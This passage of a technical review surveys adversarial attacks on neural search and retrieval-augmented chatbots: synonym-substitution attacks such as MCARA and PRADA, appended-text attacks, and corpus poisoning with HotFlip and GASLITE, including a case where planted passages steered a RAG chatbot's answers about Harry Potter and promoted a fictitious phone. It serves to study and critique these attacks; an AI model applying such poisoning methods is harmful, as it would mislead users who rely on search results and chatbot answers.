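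The attacker first trains a surrogate, an ordinary BERT dual encoder, on the rankings the system returns. Only the top result for each query counts as a positive, and the results for other queries serve as extra negatives. Unlike the real system, the surrogate gives the attacker gradients, which show how a small change to each word would affect the outcome.

The attacker next decides where the document's embedding should go. They take the 100 documents that the system returns for the target query, encode them with the surrogate and group them into five clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a reference point, since a document near one of these centres is probably near the query too. A small network then derives five versions of the target document's embedding, one for each centre. The attack's loss falls as each version moves towards its centre and away from the documents that currently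 surround the target document.

The attacker selects up to 50 words where the gradient of this loss is largest, because these words matter most. For each one, the attacker calculates which way the word's vector should move and looks for a real word in that direction. The new word must be close in meaning to the old one, according to a set of word vectors built to bring synonyms together. It must also come from the documents that the system returned for the query. Finally, the attacker uses a language model to measure the sentence's perplexity and rejects any word that pushes it above 50.

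Liu and colleagues ran the attack on 500 queries from MS MARCO's collection of 3.21 million web documents. For each query they chose 30 target documents, ten from each of three ranges of starting rank. The table shows the share of these targets that entered the top 100.

| Method | Started at 101–200 | Started at 201–1,000 | Started beyond 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for the most distinctive words | 40.9% | 28.0% | 14.4% |
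| PAT (built for rerankers) | 70.2% | 36.0% | 27.1% |
| PRADA (built for rerankers) | 74.7% | 43.1% | 33.0% |
| Query-term spamming | 88.1% | 58.0% | 35.8% |
| MCARA | 92.3% | 66.5% | 50.2% |

Spamming here means picking a random point in the document and overwriting the words that follow with words from the query. All the substitution methods had the same limit of 50 words.

The last column is stronger evidence than the first. Documents in the first column already ranked in the top 200 of 3.21 million, so they may have needed only a slightly higher score to pass rank 100, and spamming did almost as well as MCARA on them. In the last column, half of the documents from beyond rank 1,000 reached the top 100 after at most 50 word changes. Fewer documents reached the top 10, where a reader or a chatbot would see them. MCARA brought 43.5% of the nearest group and 24.4% of the farthest group into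 the top 10.

Short passages were harder to move. With up to 20 substitutions, 32.9% of passages that started between ranks 1,000 and 2,000 reached the top 100, as did 15.3% of those that started beyond rank 10,000.

Keeping the weights secret gave coCondenser little protection. On a mixed sample of target documents, MCARA succeeded 69.9% of the time with a surrogate model and 71.1% with the real model's gradients. However, the attacker needs to send enough queries to train a good surrogate, and a search company could limit those queries.

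### Why spamming beat the attacks built for rerankers

PRADA and PAT both predate MCARA. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach that MCARA adapted, in which the attacker trains a surrogate, finds the influential words and replaces them with synonyms one at a time. After each replacement, the attacker checks the document's rank in the real system and keeps the new word only if the rank has improved. On a live search engine, the attacker would have to wait for the engine to read the page again after every edit. PAT, from *Order-Disorder* (2022), adds a short phrase at the start of the document and leaves the original text unchanged. A language model keeps the phrase fluent, and another model checks that it would be a plausible continuation of the passage.

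Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of both methods to a difference between rerankers and dense retrievers. An attacker can exploit individual matches between the query's words and the document's when targeting a reranker, but has to move the document's whole embedding past those of many competing documents when targeting a dense retriever.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether documents edited to fool a reranker would still pass the retriever. PRADA improved the reranker's ranking of 96.7% of its target documents. But when they gave the edited documents to the retriever coCondenser, 55.7% ranked lower than before the edit, and 38.6% missed the top 100. With PAT, 30.2% ranked lower and 22.1% missed the top 100. An attacker who considers only the reranker can therefore cause a document to lose its place in the retriever's results.

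This experiment shows that edits transfer poorly between the two stages, but it doesn't establish that the architecture is the reason. Edits are also less effective on a reranker other than the one they were written for. In *Order-Disorder*, phrases written with a surrogate of the reranker MiniLM brought 15.2% of very low-ranked passages into MiniLM's top 100. Phrases written with a surrogate of a different reranker, BERT-Large, brought in only 6.0%.

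Spamming can also outperform other attacks on models that aren't dense retrievers. Putting the query at the start of low-ranked passages moved 74.0% of them into BERT-Large's top 20, compared with 7.2% for PAT. Wu and colleagues found that repeating query words raised 99.5% of short passages in a reranker's list, while PRADA raised 91.4%. On long documents, PRADA did better, raising 96.7% compared with 93.1% for spamming. The main advantage of PAT and PRADA over spamming was that their edits were harder to notice.

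MCARA's lead over PRADA is also hard to attribute to one cause, because Liu and colleagues changed two things and did not test them separately. MCARA uses a different loss. Unlike PRADA, it also takes its replacement words from the documents already retrieved for the query, so those words are likely to be on the query's subject.

### Detecting the edits

Spam filters catch repeated query words easily. Liu and colleagues used a detector that gives each document a spam score and flags those above a threshold. At the loosest of four thresholds, it flagged 31.4% of the documents spammed with query words and 6.9% of those edited by MCARA. At the strictest, it flagged 90.1% and 44.1%, respectively. Their results do not include a rate for unedited documents, so we cannot tell whether a search engine could use the strictest threshold without wrongly flagging too many of them.

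Five annotators also read a sample of documents and judged whether someone had tampered with each. They thought 82% of MCARA's documents were untouched, compared with 85% of the originals, 76% of PAT's, 62% of PRADA's and 6% of the spammed ones. On a fluency scale from 1 to 5, MCARA's documents averaged 3.81 and the originals 4.32.

With a sample of only 32 documents per method, a share of 82% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. The test clearly separates MCARA from spamming, but it can't show that MCARA's edits are harder to notice than PAT's, or that its edited documents are indistinguishable from unedited ones. The fluency check seems to matter, since annotators accepted only 60% of the documents when Liu and colleagues removed that check.

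### Changing a single word

Researchers have since reduced the edit to one word, though only against rerankers. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) attacked two rerankers, one based on BERT and the other on the language model T5. For each of 97 queries, both rerankers reordered 100 passages that BM25 had retrieved.

The method averages the word vectors of the query and finds the word whose vector is closest to that average. The simplest version puts this word at the start of the passage. Another version replaces the most similar word in the passage with it. Neither needs access to the reranker. A third version uses the reranker's gradients to find 20 promising positions, tries the word in each and keeps the best.

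The paper's headline success rate of 91% comes from the version that uses gradients, tested on the BERT reranker. That version succeeded in 59% to 91% of attempts across both rerankers and both sets of queries. The two versions without access succeeded in 31% to 57%, and the average gain was between two and nine places in a list of 100.

An edit counts as successful here if it raises a document's rank at all, which is a weak test. For comparison, Wu and colleagues included some deliberately crude edits, and replacing the first 50 words of a document with random words raised its rank in 65.9% of cases. On short passages, a similar edit to the first 20 words worked in only 9.3% of cases, so the one-word results on passages are probably not just the effect of disturbing the text. But Karmakar and colleagues did not try inserting a random word, which would have settled the question.

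Passages ranked between about 40 and 80 were the easiest to move. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that passages near the top already score as high as they can, while those near the bottom are too far from the subject for one word to help.

No one has tested whether one word would work on a dense retriever. There is some reason to doubt it, because Tamber and Lin found that even a full copy of the query at the start of a random passage seldom brought the passage into the top five. But their test was much harder, since the passage had to beat millions of others and a rise of a few places did not count.

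### Adding a whole document

The most effective recent attack on a dense retriever makes a much larger edit. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same retriever and reranker as Liu and colleagues, but let the attacker see only ten results per search. To collect more, the attacker submits each returned document as a new query, then does the same with the new results. On web documents, the attack worked best with about 500 texts collected this way, which takes at least 50 searches per target query.

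The attacker has already trained a surrogate on the results of a separate set of queries. They use it to encode the collected texts, group them into clusters and pick out five texts, each typical of a different cluster. Each of the five is appended in full to a copy of the target document. The attacker then replaces words in the combined text $\tilde d$ to reduce

$$\lambda\,\lVert f(\tilde d)-c\rVert^2+(1-\lambda)\bigl(1-\cos(f(\tilde d),f(q))\bigr)$$

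where $f$ is the surrogate, $c$ is the embedding of the added document and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The first term keeps the result close to the added document, and the second moves it towards the query.

The next table shows how many web documents reached the top 10.

| Edit | Started at 101–200 | Started at 201–1,000 | Started beyond 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added document only | 27.4% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
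| Replaced words only | 47.2% | 32.8% | 15.6% |
| Both (SentAttack) | 55.4% | 51.9% | 34.9% |
| MCARA | 43.5% | 28.1% | 24.4% |

For documents that started beyond rank 1,000, the two edits together worked far better than either alone. For the same documents, SentAttack's lead over MCARA was smaller within the top 100, at 57.5% to 50.2%.

The comparison with MCARA is less direct than it looks in the table. In these three groups, Wei and colleagues' figures for the older attacks on web documents match Liu and colleagues' to the decimal, even though one team used 300 queries and the other 500. The older figures therefore appear to have been copied, not measured again on the new queries. For passages, two of the older figures differ between the papers, both for the share of the nearest group that reached the top 100. MCARA's rate is 20.1% in the newer paper and 32.9% in the original, while PRADA's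 is 28.4% in the newer paper and 20.1% in the original.

Wei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why adding a document should help. They assume that the embedding of a combined text is roughly a weighted average of the embeddings of its parts. If all the vectors have length 1, the gain in relevance score is then at least

$$\alpha\,\bigl(q\cdot c-q\cdot d\bigr)-\eta-2\delta$$

Here $d$ is the original document's embedding, $\alpha$ is the share of the combined text that comes from the added document, $\eta$ is the error in the averaging assumption, and $\delta$ is the largest distance between the surrogate's embedding of a text and the real model's. Suppose the original has a similarity of 0.2 with the query, the added document has 0.6, and the two are equally long. If $\eta$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the score rises by 0.2. The argument holds only if the added document is closer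 to the query than the original is.

Wei and colleagues' own examples do not fit this neatly. For the query "hillsborough community college president", the attacker picked out mostly dictionary entries, which suggests that the repeated searches had drifted off the subject. The researchers added one of these, an entry for the verb "linger", to three unrelated passages.

| Subject of the passage | Original rank | After adding the entry | After replacing words as well |
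|---|---|---|---|
| What the acronym GRIP stands for | 1,025 | 2 | 18 |
| The meaning of "plaza" in Hindi | 8,067 | 243 | 1 |
| Why midnight is 12 am | beyond 10,000 | 243 | 1 |

None of the edited passages contains anything about the college or its president. A different entry for "linger" dropped the GRIP passage to rank 6,662. Either that entry was further from the query than the passage itself, or the averaging assumption fails badly for these texts. Replacing words then moved the GRIP passage from rank 2 to 18, so edits that were an improvement under the surrogate lowered the passage's rank in the real system.

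### After the reranker

An edited document only needs to rank high in the retriever's list if the system passes those results straight to a language model, but a reranker adds a second stage it must get through. Both teams that attacked coCondenser passed their successful documents on to a reranker, PROP. Multiplying the success rates of the two stages estimates the share of target documents that reached the final top 10.

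| Attack and starting rank | Entered the retriever's top 100 | Of those, in the reranker's top 10 | Share of all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCARA, 101–200 | 92.3% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| MCARA, 201–1,000 | 66.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| MCARA, beyond 1,000 | 50.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SentAttack, 101–200 | 93.7% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| SentAttack, 201–1,000 | 84.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| SentAttack, beyond 1,000 | 57.5% | 4.9% | 2.8% |

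Reranking with PROP removed most of MCARA's effect. In the easiest group, MCARA put 43.5% of its documents in the retriever's top 10, but only about 5% were in the top 10 after reranking.

Rerankers do much worse against text written to fool them. In *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), the attacker takes a sentence from the target document and moves its embedding step by step towards the query or the top-ranked document. A model turns the new embedding back into words, and the attacker inserts the resulting sentence into the document. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, which trains a language model on sentences that have already raised documents in a reranker's list. CRAFT then tries several new sentences in several positions and keeps the version that ranks highest.

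The CRAFT experiments used a MiniLM reranker that ordered 1,000 passages retrieved by BM25. With one added sentence, 44.5% of the passages that started between ranks 51 and 100 reached the top 10, as did 22.2% of the five lowest-ranked. RankZephyr, a reranker built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, was more resistant. The same sentences brought 19.0% of the first group and 5.6% of the second into its top 10.

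In EMPRA's original results, almost 96% of the passages from ranks 51 to 100 and 65% of the lowest-ranked passages reached the top 10. When Bigdeli and colleagues reran it for the CRAFT comparison, the figures were 43.5% and 10.7%. The two papers have the same lead author, and a difference this large between them is a reason not to rely on the higher figures.

In these experiments, BM25 chose the candidates before anyone edited them, so the edited passages never had to get through the first stage. One result from CRAFT suggests that some might. When a dense model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, reordered the candidates, sentences written to fool MiniLM brought 27.6% of the easier group into its top 10 and 84.6% into its top 50. These sentences transferred better than PRADA's edits, perhaps because a whole sentence on the query's subject affects an embedding more reliably than scattered synonyms do.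 Searching the full collection would be a harder test.

### How large the edits are

The amount of text the papers change varies by a factor of about a hundred, though they describe their edits as small or minimal. Web documents in MS MARCO average 1,129 words, and passages average 58.

| Attack | Kind of model attacked | Edit | Approximate share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | Reranker | One word inserted or replaced | 1% of a passage |
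| PRADA | Reranker | Synonyms, up to 50 in a document or 20 in a passage | 4% of a document, 8% of a passage |
| MCARA | Dense retriever | Synonyms, with the same limits | At most 13% of a document, 25% of a passage |
| PAT | Reranker | Six words added | 10% of a passage |
| CRAFT | Reranker | One sentence of about 20 tokens added | A quarter to a third of a passage |
| SentAttack | Dense retriever | A whole document added, other words replaced | About 100% |

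The percentage for MCARA depends on what counts as the document. Fifty words are 4.4% of an average web document, but Wu and colleagues, whose simplest comparison methods also replaced 50 words, put the share at 13.0%. That implies a text of about 385 words, presumably because BERT-based models process at most 512 tokens. The 13.0% figure is the relevant one for explaining the change in score, though a person reading the whole page would notice a change closer to 4.4%.

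PRADA's actual edits were well below its limit because the attacker discarded every replacement that did not help. Liu and colleagues report only the limit for MCARA.

SentAttack makes a large edit. In the GRIP example, the attacker adds a 30-word dictionary entry to a 29-word passage. Wei and colleagues drop the requirement that the edit go unnoticed. They argue that an advertiser or a corpus poisoner only needs the system to retrieve the text, which makes sense for a RAG system in which nobody reads the sources. SentAttack's success rates therefore don't measure how far a document can move while still looking untouched, which is what Liu and colleagues wanted to find out.

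Wei and colleagues measured fluency with GPT-4o mini instead of human readers. They report scores of 3.77 out of 5 for SentAttack and 3.81 for MCARA. The MCARA score is identical to the average that Liu and colleagues' annotators gave, so Wei and colleagues appear to be comparing a language model's rating with a human one.

### Whether the edits changed relevance

A rise in rank is an error only if the document has not become more useful. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" doesn't change its usefulness, but many of the replacements in these attacks are not true synonyms. PRADA allows any word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's vector. SentAttack's threshold is 0.8, but in the passage about "plaza" it still changed "Hindi" to "Minneapolis" in one place and to "Kumar" in another. Such changes make a text less accurate without making it more relevant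 to a college president.

Wu and colleagues checked most carefully whether the edits preserved meaning. Three people compared 360 edited documents with the originals and scored each pair from 0 to 2, where 2 meant complete agreement in meaning. PRADA's edits averaged 1.37, so at least three in ten of their ratings were below 2. An automatic measure had put the similarity between the same kinds of documents at 95.2%. Karmakar and colleagues used only an automatic measure of this type and reported 0.96 to 0.98. A score that high is expected when only one word in a passage changes, even if that word changes the meaning.

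Added text has the opposite problem, because it may make the document more relevant. SentAttack appends a document meant to be typical of what the system returns for the query. If that document answers the query, the combined page does too, and the retriever is right to rank it higher, even if the original text is an advertisement. Wei and colleagues do not report how often this happened. EMPRA can steer its added sentence towards the top-ranked document, which may well contain the answer. CRAFT forbids sentences that answer or repeat the query, but its language model reads the five best documents before writing, and each sentence must include at least five of their key terms or similar words.

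The target documents may also have been somewhat relevant before the edits. MS MARCO usually labels only one relevant document per query, so an unlabeled page at rank 120 could still be a reasonable result, and moving it to rank 90 would then be a minor error or none. Documents from beyond rank 1,000 are less likely to be relevant.

Liu and colleagues limited the number of replacements and required each new word to resemble the old one, but their annotators judged only whether the text read well and looked unedited. Wei and colleagues tested fluency, grammar and whether the added text could plausibly follow the original. Neither team asked anyone to judge whether the edits had made the documents more relevant to the query.

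## What can an attacker do with full access to the model?

A white-box attacker has the model's weights, so they don't need a surrogate. This is the worst case for a search system, and it is realistic because some products run on published retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif cite the search engine Meilisearch and the chat application OpenWebUI as examples.

Worst-case tests also indicate the most that attackers with less access could achieve, but only if the attack used in the test is close to the best possible. A retriever that withstands a weak attack may still be easy to manipulate, so much of the work since 2023 has gone into developing stronger attacks.

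### New passages instead of edited documents

An attacker who edits a real document, as in MCARA, has to keep most of it intact. In corpus poisoning, the attacker instead inserts a new passage, which can contain any words in any order and can target thousands of queries at once.

The success rates also measure different things. For MCARA, Liu and colleagues counted how many edited documents rose into the top results for one query. In corpus poisoning experiments, researchers count how many queries, usually ones the attacker has not seen, return a planted document among the top results.

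It is also easier to tell whether a high rank is an error, because most of the inserted text is a jumble of words that cannot answer a question and so should not rank near the top. The attacker can still put a readable message in front of the jumble.

### Aiming at the average query

Suppose an attacker wants one passage $a$ to reach the top $k$ for as many queries as possible. It does so for a query $q$ when it scores higher than the document now in place $k$. Write $\varepsilon_q$ for that document's score, $E$ for the function that turns a text into its embedding, and $Q$ for a sample of queries. The attacker's goal is then

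$$\max_a\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\bigl[E(q)\cdot E(a)>\varepsilon_q\bigr]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The attacker cannot calculate this without reading the collection, because the values of $\varepsilon_q$ depend on it. The count also moves in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

Ben-Tov and Sharif replace the count with the average score. Because the dot product is linear, the average over queries is the same as a single dot product with the average query:

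$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\cdot E(a)=\Bigl(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\Bigr)\cdot E(a)=c\cdot E(a)$$

The vector $c$ is the centroid of the queries. The attacker calculates it once and then looks for a text whose embedding points in the same direction.

One planted text can rank first for two queries if their vectors are close enough together. For example, if two query vectors of length 1 lie 30° on either side of an axis, their centroid is on the axis, and a text planted there has a cosine of 0.87 with both. If the best genuine document for each query has a cosine of 0.80, the planted text ranks first for both. With the queries at 60° on either side, the planted text's cosine with each falls to 0.50, and it ranks below both genuine documents.

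With cosine similarity, the best average score that one passage can reach is the length of the centroid, which depends only on how alike the queries are:

$$\lVert c\rVert^2=\frac{1}{|Q|^2}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{q'\in Q}\cos(q,q')$$

The sum includes each query paired with itself. In the example, $\lVert c\rVert$ is 0.87 for the closer pair and 0.50 for the wider one.

The wider pair also shows that a passage with a higher average similarity can win fewer queries. A passage on the axis averages 0.50 but wins neither query. A passage placed exactly on one query wins that query, although its average is only 0.25, because its cosine is 1 with that query and −0.5 with the other. Attackers therefore group similar queries and write a passage for each group's centroid. In the example, two passages would win both queries. The more varied the queries, the more passages the attacker has to insert. Ben-Tov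 and Sharif proved that finding the best possible grouping is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for large sets, so they use k-means, a standard clustering method.

### Choosing the words

A centroid is easy to calculate, but finding a text whose embedding lies near it is hard because an attacker can only replace whole tokens, not adjust the text in arbitrarily small steps. The usual method is HotFlip, which was introduced in 2018 to attack text classifiers.

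Each token enters the model as a vector. The gradient $g_i$ shows how the score would respond to a tiny change in the vector at position $i$. HotFlip uses it to estimate the effect of replacing token $t_i$ with another token $t'$:

$$\Delta\approx(e_{t'}-e_{t_i})\cdot g_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the input vector of token $t$. A single matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, about 30,000 in BERT-based retrievers.

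The estimate is linear, but replacing a token is a large jump, and the score may curve along the way. For example, suppose the gradient is (2, −1), the current token is at (0.1, 0.3), and two candidates are at (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.4). The estimated gains are 0.9 and 1.1, so the second candidate looks better, but the real gains might be 0.6 and 0.2. The attacker therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, then runs the model with each shortlisted token in the text to get its exact score. The attacker keeps the best replacement and moves on to another position.

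### The first corpus poisoning attack on dense retrievers

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used HotFlip in this way. They began with a random passage of 50 tokens and made 5,000 attempts to improve it, each time picking a random position and trying the 100 most promising tokens there. They wrote the passages using training queries and tested them on other queries from the same source.

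Two years later, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reran the same code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025). The table gives both sets of attack success rates at 20 on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of Google queries with a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages.

| Retriever | 1 passage: 2023 | Rerun | 10 passages: 2023 | Rerun | 50 passages: 2023 | Rerun |
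|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 48.4% | 52.5% | 84.0% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 14.7% | 14.3% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 7.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

The results mostly agree. The main exception is the fine-tuned Contriever with one passage, where the rerun's success rate was almost a hundred times the original. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the 2023 paper, but the rerun's success rate was also much higher with 10 and 50 passages, so a single mistyped number cannot fully explain the gap.

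They also compared results on MS MARCO, but each figure from a single run there is a whole multiple of 1/43. This suggests that they tested only 43 queries, while the full test set has 6,980. The NQ comparison is therefore more reliable.

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, Zhong and colleagues' success rate on NQ was at least 50% for every retriever in the table. But each passage took about four hours to generate on one graphics processor in the rerun. Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes, partly by calculating the score against the centroid instead of against each query in turn. By the algebra above, the two calculations give the same gradient, and the success rates were similar.

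### Where the 2023 attack worked and where it failed

Passages written for one collection often worked in another. Zhong and colleagues wrote 50 passages for NQ queries against Contriever, then inserted them into other collections. The success rate at 20 was 94.1% on financial questions, 97.2% on Quora questions and 69.6% on a collection of arguments.

To test whether this happened only because the collections contain similar queries, they planted a single passage for each test query, the one that worked best on the most similar training query. The success rate fell from 94.1% to 74.5% on the financial questions, and from 76.1% to 25.2% on a collection of scientific papers. Much of the original success must therefore have come from passages aimed at quite different queries. But this experiment used only Contriever, which was unusually easy to attack.

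Against the fine-tuned Contriever, 20-token passages worked as well as 100-token ones. ColBERT, which compares the query with a vector for each token, was harder to mislead. Fifty passages of 50 tokens succeeded on 11.5% of NQ queries, and lengthening them to 250 tokens raised this to 20.1%.

The attack worked less often when the passages had to contain a fixed message. Ten passages that each began with a sentence about a conspiracy theory reached Contriever's top 20 for 59.6% of queries, compared with 98.1% for ten unrestricted passages.

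Zhong and colleagues' attack failed against BM25. Neither the Contriever passages nor passages optimised for BM25 itself reached the top 20 for any query. The search for a good BM25 passage ended in a single common word, such as "what", repeated 50 times. The attack failed because, in the BM25 formula, a word adds nothing for queries that don't contain it, and a short passage cannot hold the rare words of thousands of different queries. If the attacker knows the query, however, copying it into a passage raises the passage's BM25 score.

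The passages rarely worked on a dense retriever other than the one they were written for. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar models and no successes between different families. In the rerun, the success rate was 0.0% for most combinations of models.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no sample of queries and instead groups documents from the collection and targets the centroid of each group. On two collections, planted passages amounting to 0.01% of the documents reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries with both versions of Contriever, but the attack had little effect on DPR. The percentage makes the attack look smaller than it was. One of the collections has only 8,674 documents, so 0.01% is a single passage, but that passage had about a thousandth as many competitors as it would have in MS MARCO.

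### A stronger search

Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, uses the basic HotFlip method with a better search. HotFlip changes one token for each gradient it calculates, while GASLITE changes up to 20 and checks the exact score after each change. GASLITE also averages the gradient over 50 slightly different versions of the text, which makes the straight-line estimate more reliable.

GASLITE's last improvement is to discard, during the search, token sequences that can't come from any text. The search works on tokens, but an attacker inserts text. If the attacker writes such a sequence out as words, the retriever splits the words into different tokens and the passage loses its chosen embedding. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that Zhong and colleagues' method sometimes did worse than copying the query, mainly because of this problem.

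Removing any of the three improvements weakened the attack. In a test with one passage about Harry Potter against the retriever E5, the full method succeeded on 84.6% of the queries it had used for the search. The success rate fell to 80.7% without the changes to several tokens at once, to 74.4% without the token check, and to 71.2% without the averaged gradient.

An individual could run GASLITE, since generating each passage took up to about 55 minutes on a single gaming graphics card.

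### One known query

In the main experiments, Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked nine retrievers that searched MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. Most of the retrievers have about 110 million parameters. Every planted passage began with a fixed message, followed by 100 optimised tokens. The attacks targeted one known query, a topic, or all queries.

GASLITE was tested on 50 known queries from MS MARCO, targeting one at a time with a single planted passage. Each passage contained a toxic statement unrelated to the query. The statement never reached the top ten on its own, but with GASLITE's tokens added, it ranked first for every query on all nine retrievers.

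Copying the query after the message, with no optimisation, put the passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. These rates are far higher than most of those Tamber and Lin got by putting one copy of a query in a random passage. The messages here were short, so there was less unrelated text to dilute the query, and Tamber and Lin counted only passages that reached the top five.

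Ben-Tov and Sharif later tested three newer models, including the smallest Qwen3-Embedding. On that model, GASLITE's passage ranked first for 96% of queries, and a passage with the query copied after the message ranked first for 98%. An attacker who knows the exact query may therefore not need the model's weights.

### A whole topic

Attacks on a topic are a better test of how much access to the weights helps an attacker. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight words that recur in MS MARCO queries, such as "Potter", "vaccine", "mortgage" and "Boston". For each word, the attacker received half of the queries containing it and wrote up to ten passages, which were tested on the other half. In the attack on all queries, the attacker received 25,000 varied queries and wrote 100 passages, which were tested on about 7,000 other queries. The table shows attack success rates at 10.

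| Retriever | Topic, 1 passage | Topic, 10 passages | All queries, 100 passages | All queries, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| multi-qa-MPNet | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
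| GTR-T5 | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| all-MPNet | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

With ten passages, about one in every 900,000 in the collection, the attack on a topic succeeded for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers. The average success rate across all nine was about 60%, compared with 16% for Zhong and colleagues' method and 1% for passages filled with copies of sample queries. Copying a query works when that query is the only target, but it rarely works for a whole topic because people type queries that differ from the copied ones.

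The test queries resembled the ones the attacker had seen. They all contained the topic word, and popular questions such as the price of an iPhone appeared in both halves in slightly different wording. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test on the 30% of queries least like any the attacker had seen. Success fell from 64% to 57% for "iPhone" and from 72% to 59% for "mortgage", so near-duplicates explain only a small part of the result. An attacker may not need real queries, since the attack sometimes did about as well with about 250 queries per topic generated by a language model.

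In another comparison, the attacker could see the top result for each sample query and had a language model summarise those results. Adding the summaries after the message produced readable, on-topic text. Ten such passages succeeded against E5 for 18% of "Potter" queries and 2% of "mortgage" queries, while GASLITE reached 81% and 72%. Being on topic is evidently not enough to outrank millions of genuine passages, many of which are also on topic.

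The attack also worked on newer models. Ten passages succeeded on 53.5% of topic queries with GTE-ModernBERT, 43.0% with the smallest Qwen3-Embedding and 20.3% with the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella. For Qwen3-Embedding, the rate ranged from 25.8% for "iPhone" to 74.2% for "Potter". In their 2026 comparison of retrievers built on large language models, Li and colleagues also found that white-box success varied greatly between retrievers, for reasons the next section examines.

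### Every query at once

The attack on all queries was much weaker. Even with 100 passages, it reached the top ten for less than 20% of queries on seven of the nine retrievers, and for less than 1% on two of those seven. This is because, as in the example with two queries, the vectors for queries about politics, cooking and finance point in many directions, and 100 centroids cannot be close to all of them.

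Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how often the attack would succeed if the attacker could plant vectors exactly at the centroids, without having to find words that produce them (last column of the table). For MiniLM, these ideal vectors succeeded on only 1.3% of queries, so a better search for words would hardly help. For E5, they succeeded on 47.1%, almost five times the rate of the actual passages. The attack's low success rate on E5 therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to find the right words, and a better search method could raise it. The gap between ideal vectors and actual passages is even wider for Arctic.

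An attacker could do better than the ideal vectors. The centroid isn't always the best target, as the wider pair of queries showed, and a retriever that ranks by dot product may give a planted passage a longer vector than the calculation assumed. Success also grows with the number of planted passages, and 1,000 would still be only about 0.01% of MS MARCO.

### A chatbot and an invented phone

Ben-Tov and Sharif then reused their "Potter" passages in a working RAG application. They loaded the seven Harry Potter novels into OpenWebUI, which uses MiniLM as its default retriever, and inserted the ten passages at random places in the first book. The message in each passage described Harry as self-absorbed and undeserving of fame. OpenWebUI split the books into chunks its own way, so many chunks mixed planted and genuine text. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers.

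The test used 20 generated questions about how Harry comes across in the books. For 13 of them, the three chunks given to the language model included a planted passage, and seven answers were negative about Harry. Without the optimised tokens, the inserted message was among the chunks for one question, and no answer was negative.

These rates are rough because they come from only 20 questions. The questions also suited the attacker, since "Is Harry Potter egotistic?" is close to the message's topic. But the plain message was just as close and was almost never retrieved, so the optimised tokens must have got the passages retrieved. The passages also still worked after the application had split them up and searched a collection they were not written for.

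In the other case study, Ben-Tov and Sharif promoted a phone brand that does not exist. They used a language model to write 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask and 200 passages promoting real brands, and they added the passages to MS MARCO. Ten plain advertisements for the invented brand never reached E5's top ten. After GASLITE extended these advertisements, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of the questions held back for testing. Apple's products, which are mentioned in about 115,000 passages in the collection, appeared for 75.0%.

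The same language model wrote the attacker's questions and the test questions, so the test questions probably resembled the attacker's more than real shoppers' questions would. The planted advertisements were also at least about phones. But the attacker still matched Apple's visibility with ten passages, even though the advertisement described the phone as deleting its owner's photos.

### Changing the embedding first

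HotFlip-type attacks change words and then check how the embedding changes. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works from the embedding back to words. The attacker takes a document that already ranks first for some query, without knowing the query, and produces a nonsense text with nearly the same embedding.

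To do this, the attacker trains a reconstruction model that turns the retriever's token vectors back into words. It recovered about 99% of the tokens in ordinary Wikipedia passages. A small network $\varphi$ then alters the document's token vectors $e_d$, and the attacker trains it to reduce

$$\text{MSE}\bigl(\varphi(e_d),e_d\bigr)-\min(\text{CE},5)$$

The first term is the average squared difference between the new vectors and the old ones, so reducing it keeps the embedding close to the original. CE measures how badly the reconstructed text matches the original words, and the attacker wants it to be high. Without the limit of 5, the network would keep changing words even if this moved the embedding further from the original.

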